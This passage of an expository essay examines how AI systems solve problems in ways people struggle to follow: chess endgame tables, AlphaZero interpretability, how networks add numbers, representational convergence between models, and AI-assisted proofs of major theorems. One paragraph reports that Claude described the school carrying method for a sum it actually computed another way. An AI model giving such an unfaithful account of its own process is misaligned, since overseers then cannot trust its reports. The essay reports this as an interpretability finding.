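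Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, printed in full an extreme example in which White has a rook and a knight against two knights and needs 243 moves to capture one of the knights safely, with best play by both sides. According to ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*, Helmut Conrady and Ken Thompson later found that the longest win in this endgame takes 262 moves to reach checkmate. Anyone can see that the moves are legal, and the endgame table shows that nothing is faster, but even grandmasters can't tell what most of the moves are for. Stiller calls the analysis of such positions "fairly impenetrable".

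The tables also corrected some old opinions. In 1763 Giovanni Lolli agreed with earlier writers that a queen can't generally beat two bishops, and players believed this until Thompson's computer found wins of up to 71 moves. Most standard works considered rook and bishop against two knights a draw, but Stiller's program showed that it is generally a win that can take 223 moves. Friedrich Amelung, a Latvian player, had argued in the early 1900s that the knights' defence was hopeless, but later experts dismissed his claim. People can therefore judge a position correctly even if they can't find the best moves.

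Some of the computer's discoveries do have simple explanations. In one of Stiller's positions, Black's rook is stuck in a corner because White's bishop guards its only way out, and White's two knights protect each other. The result depends on which king gets to that corner first. White's king does if it is Black's turn, but if it is White's turn, White has to waste a move with the bishop and the game is a draw.

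A short program can build the table and print the 243-move line, but it has to work through about 7.7 billion arrangements of the pieces. A person needs a rule that is short and quick to apply, and nobody has found one for this endgame.

"Optimal" here means winning as fast as possible. A table that counts moves to checkmate may give a different best move from one that counts moves to the next capture. If only the result counts, every move that keeps the win is equally good. People mate with a rook by driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, which may take a few moves longer than necessary but always works. Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, used tables to derive strategies of this kind automatically. Their method divides an endgame into stages with different objectives and learns how to judge positions in each stage. The aim was play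 that reaches its goals as reliably as a human expert's, though not always as quickly. In simple endgames, then, a player can think in subgoals without ever spoiling a win.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. Given a position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and the search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network.

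They started with concepts that a programmer can define exactly, such as whether a player still has both bishops, or how safe the king is according to the chess program Stockfish. They tried to predict each concept's value from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions, tested them on 30,000 others, and repeated this for every layer at many stages of the network's training.

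Many concepts were hard to predict until about 32,000 training steps, after which accuracy rose quickly. Predictions from the raw board or from an untrained network were worse, so training had made the information easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's evaluation of who was winning from piece counts alone. After 128,000 steps, the weights on each type of piece were close to the values beginners learn, in which a knight is worth about three pawns and a queen about nine.

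This is good evidence that some human chess concepts are useful to any strong player, because AlphaZero trained without human games. It is weaker evidence about how AlphaZero chooses its moves, because a concept extracted from a network may play no part in its decisions. The test positions came from human games, so the study couldn't find concepts that matter only in positions people never reach. It also left most of what happens in the later layers unexplained. As AlphaZero got stronger, its network matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely at first, then less closely.

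AlphaZero also learned openings in a different order from people. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players adopted other first moves only gradually. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely, then narrowed them down. Measured by entropy, the variety of first moves in human games grew from the equivalent of 1.3 equally likely moves to 3.7, while AlphaZero's fell from 20 to about 7. McGrath and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the historical games are mostly by good players, whereas AlphaZero's include those it played as a beginner.

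AlphaZero's choice of moves also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts now consider equally good. Two of four runs gave the knight move about 90 percent of the probability, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. All four runs used the same rules, design and amount of training. When two methods are about equally good, chance can decide which one a solver uses.

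### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) developed a method to find non-human concepts in AlphaZero. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search chose with others that it rejected, then looked for the simplest direction along which the chosen sequence scored higher at every step.

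Many of the candidates were familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two stages:

1. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 percent of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should help with positions that the student hasn't seen. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
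2. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than the same number of patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1 percent of those that were left.

Fewer than 2 percent of the candidates passed both tests. The second test measures novelty by how AlphaZero's network represents human games, so a candidate could pass even if some grandmaster had already thought of it but hadn't used it in those games.

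Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
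| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. All four players improved, but no comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters might simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players.

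Two of the puzzles show how AlphaZero's play differs from that of human players. In one, White's queen and rooks are close to a weakened enemy king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero moves the queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep the advantage. In another, it uses a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster had originally suggested. It later gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which works only because of that pawn move.

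Grandmasters know about regrouping, provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but they were surprised by how and when AlphaZero combined these ideas. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which concepts usually matter in which positions and stop considering the rest, whereas AlphaZero formed its own associations. AlphaZero isn't a perfect player, so its choices don't show what an optimal player would do. But it learned its ideas without people, and some of the best human players could partly learn them from a few examples.

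### How networks add

Arithmetic is easier to study because researchers can sometimes work out a network's whole method. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add whole numbers on a 113-hour clock, where 112 + 3 gives 2, using 30 percent of the possible sums as examples. At first the network only memorised these examples, but after much more training it got nearly all the other sums right.

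Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, 8 o'clock is at 240° and 7 o'clock is at 210°. Adding the angles gives 450°, one full turn plus 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The network doesn't add the angles directly. It stores their sines and cosines and combines them with identities that students learn in trigonometry, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b.

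For 240° and 210°, the right-hand side is 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the matching formula for the sine gives 1. Only 90° has that cosine and sine. With 113 hours, neighbouring angles are so close that a wrong answer can score 0.998 when the right one scores 1. The network therefore does the calculation at five rotation speeds, and only the right answer scores well at all of them.

People know these identities but don't use them to add. The network was trained only on addition problems and their answers, so it discovered a piece of human mathematics without human help and used it in a way few people would think of. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed later in 2023 that similar networks sometimes learn another method, which averages the two points on the circle, and that small changes in design can determine which method a network learns.

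Language models also use circles to represent numbers. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three medium-sized models represent whole numbers along a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several circles. One of the circles repeats every ten numbers, so a number's position on it corresponds to its last digit.

Researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 without writing any steps. They found two parallel processes. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate that the sum lies between 88 and 97, combined with the last digit, gives 95.

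When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It presumably learned this explanation from human writing and learned separately how to get sums right. This limits what one can conclude from the finding that reasoning models, like people, write more when a sum involves a carry. A model may add column by column when it writes out its working and use another method when it doesn't.

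The hidden method partly resembles human thinking, since people also have a rough sense of quantity and memorise sums of single digits. But it would be odd for a person to combine the two in this way without carrying anything. The tracing is incomplete, and Anthropic's researchers said their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Agreeing with each other but not with people

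In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis* that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They tested this with about 1,000 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to the picture's own caption, and counted how many of them belonged to those ten pictures.

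Better language models agreed more with vision models about which items are close neighbours, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, though most of the neighbours still differ. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that such scores can rise with network size even when the networks share nothing. After they corrected for this, agreement about the overall arrangement of items mostly disappeared, but agreement about close neighbours remained.

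Another test is whether one model's internal codes can be translated into another's. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues did this for text models without any examples of the same text in both. Their method relied only on the two sets of codes having a similar shape. This goes further than the theorem about natural latents, which doesn't provide a way to find a translation. However, all these models were trained on text that people wrote or pictures that people took, so their codes may be similar because of this shared data rather than because there is one best way to represent the world.

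Models can also become more like each other without becoming more like people. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. People read surprising words more slowly. According to Davidson's summary of the research, surprisal predicted reading times better as language models improved, but larger models trained on more data depart from this trend.

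In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found a likely reason why larger models match human reading times less well. Large models are too good at predicting rare words, especially names, so they underestimate how long people spend on them. In the experiments, models matched human readers best after about two billion tokens of training, then got worse. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute covers about 220 million words in 20 years, so the best-matching models had already been trained on far more text than a person reads. The mismatch in larger models therefore needn't mean they process text differently from people, since a person who remembered trillions of words might not slow down at rare names either.

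Vision models show a similar pattern. In 2022 Thomas Fel and colleagues compared the parts of a picture that people and 84 networks rely on to recognise an object. As networks had become more accurate, they had come to rely on different parts from people. But when the researchers also trained networks to use the parts that people use, the match improved and accuracy didn't suffer. The less human strategy was therefore a result of ordinary training and wasn't necessary for good performance.

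### Proofs that people have to translate

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, so experts could judge whether the methods were familiar. Some of the proofs needed little rewriting. For example, the mathematician Terence Tao found that an AI proof about one of Paul Erdős's problems used more advanced number theory than necessary. He turned it into an elementary argument in about half an hour. The 3SUM proof took more work to rewrite, though most of its ingredients were old.

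An earlier result by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, combined familiar ideas with an unusual amount of searching. According to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself check its work. Two Anthropic mathematicians then worked out how the result related to earlier research. Anthropic presents the result as an extension of mathematicians' ideas.

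Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the hypothesis itself in November 2026 as code for the proof-checking program Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says it is 17 million lines long. Several independent checkers accepted it, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean has full confidence in it.

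Nobody can yet say how new the proof's methods are, which Understanding AI attributes to its length, breadth and rough state. People contributed to the proof. In a news story quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz said that Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. Alpöge said that Claude was far ahead by the end. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand.

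Before the proof appeared, an interviewer asked mathematicians how they would feel about a proof that a computer could verify but nobody could follow. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises their answers. Daniel Litt said mathematicians could work through a badly explained proof, perhaps with help from AI, but one too complex to read in a lifetime would change little for them beyond making them surer of the result. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thought researchers could make progress by splitting such a proof into parts. Jordan Ellenberg said he wouldn't regard a proof nobody can read as a proof for him.

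It isn't clear which of Litt's kinds this proof belongs to. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* gives its length as 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. But Lean code spells out many small steps that a mathematician would skip, so an explanation for people could be much shorter. As with the 243-move chess win, anyone with the right training can check a single step, but there is no account of what the steps are for.

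Such an account may not exist. Tao pointed out in the same interviews that solving a problem doesn't always produce a clear explanation. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Computers helped to prove it in 1976 by checking a very large number of cases, but it still has no conceptually clear proof.

On the day Alpöge announced the result, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of about 900 pages that he had written over almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers it credible and says it takes a completely different approach. If the proof holds up, the Riemann hypothesis has at least two very different proofs, and the problem's difficulty didn't force Claude and Masullo to use the same method.
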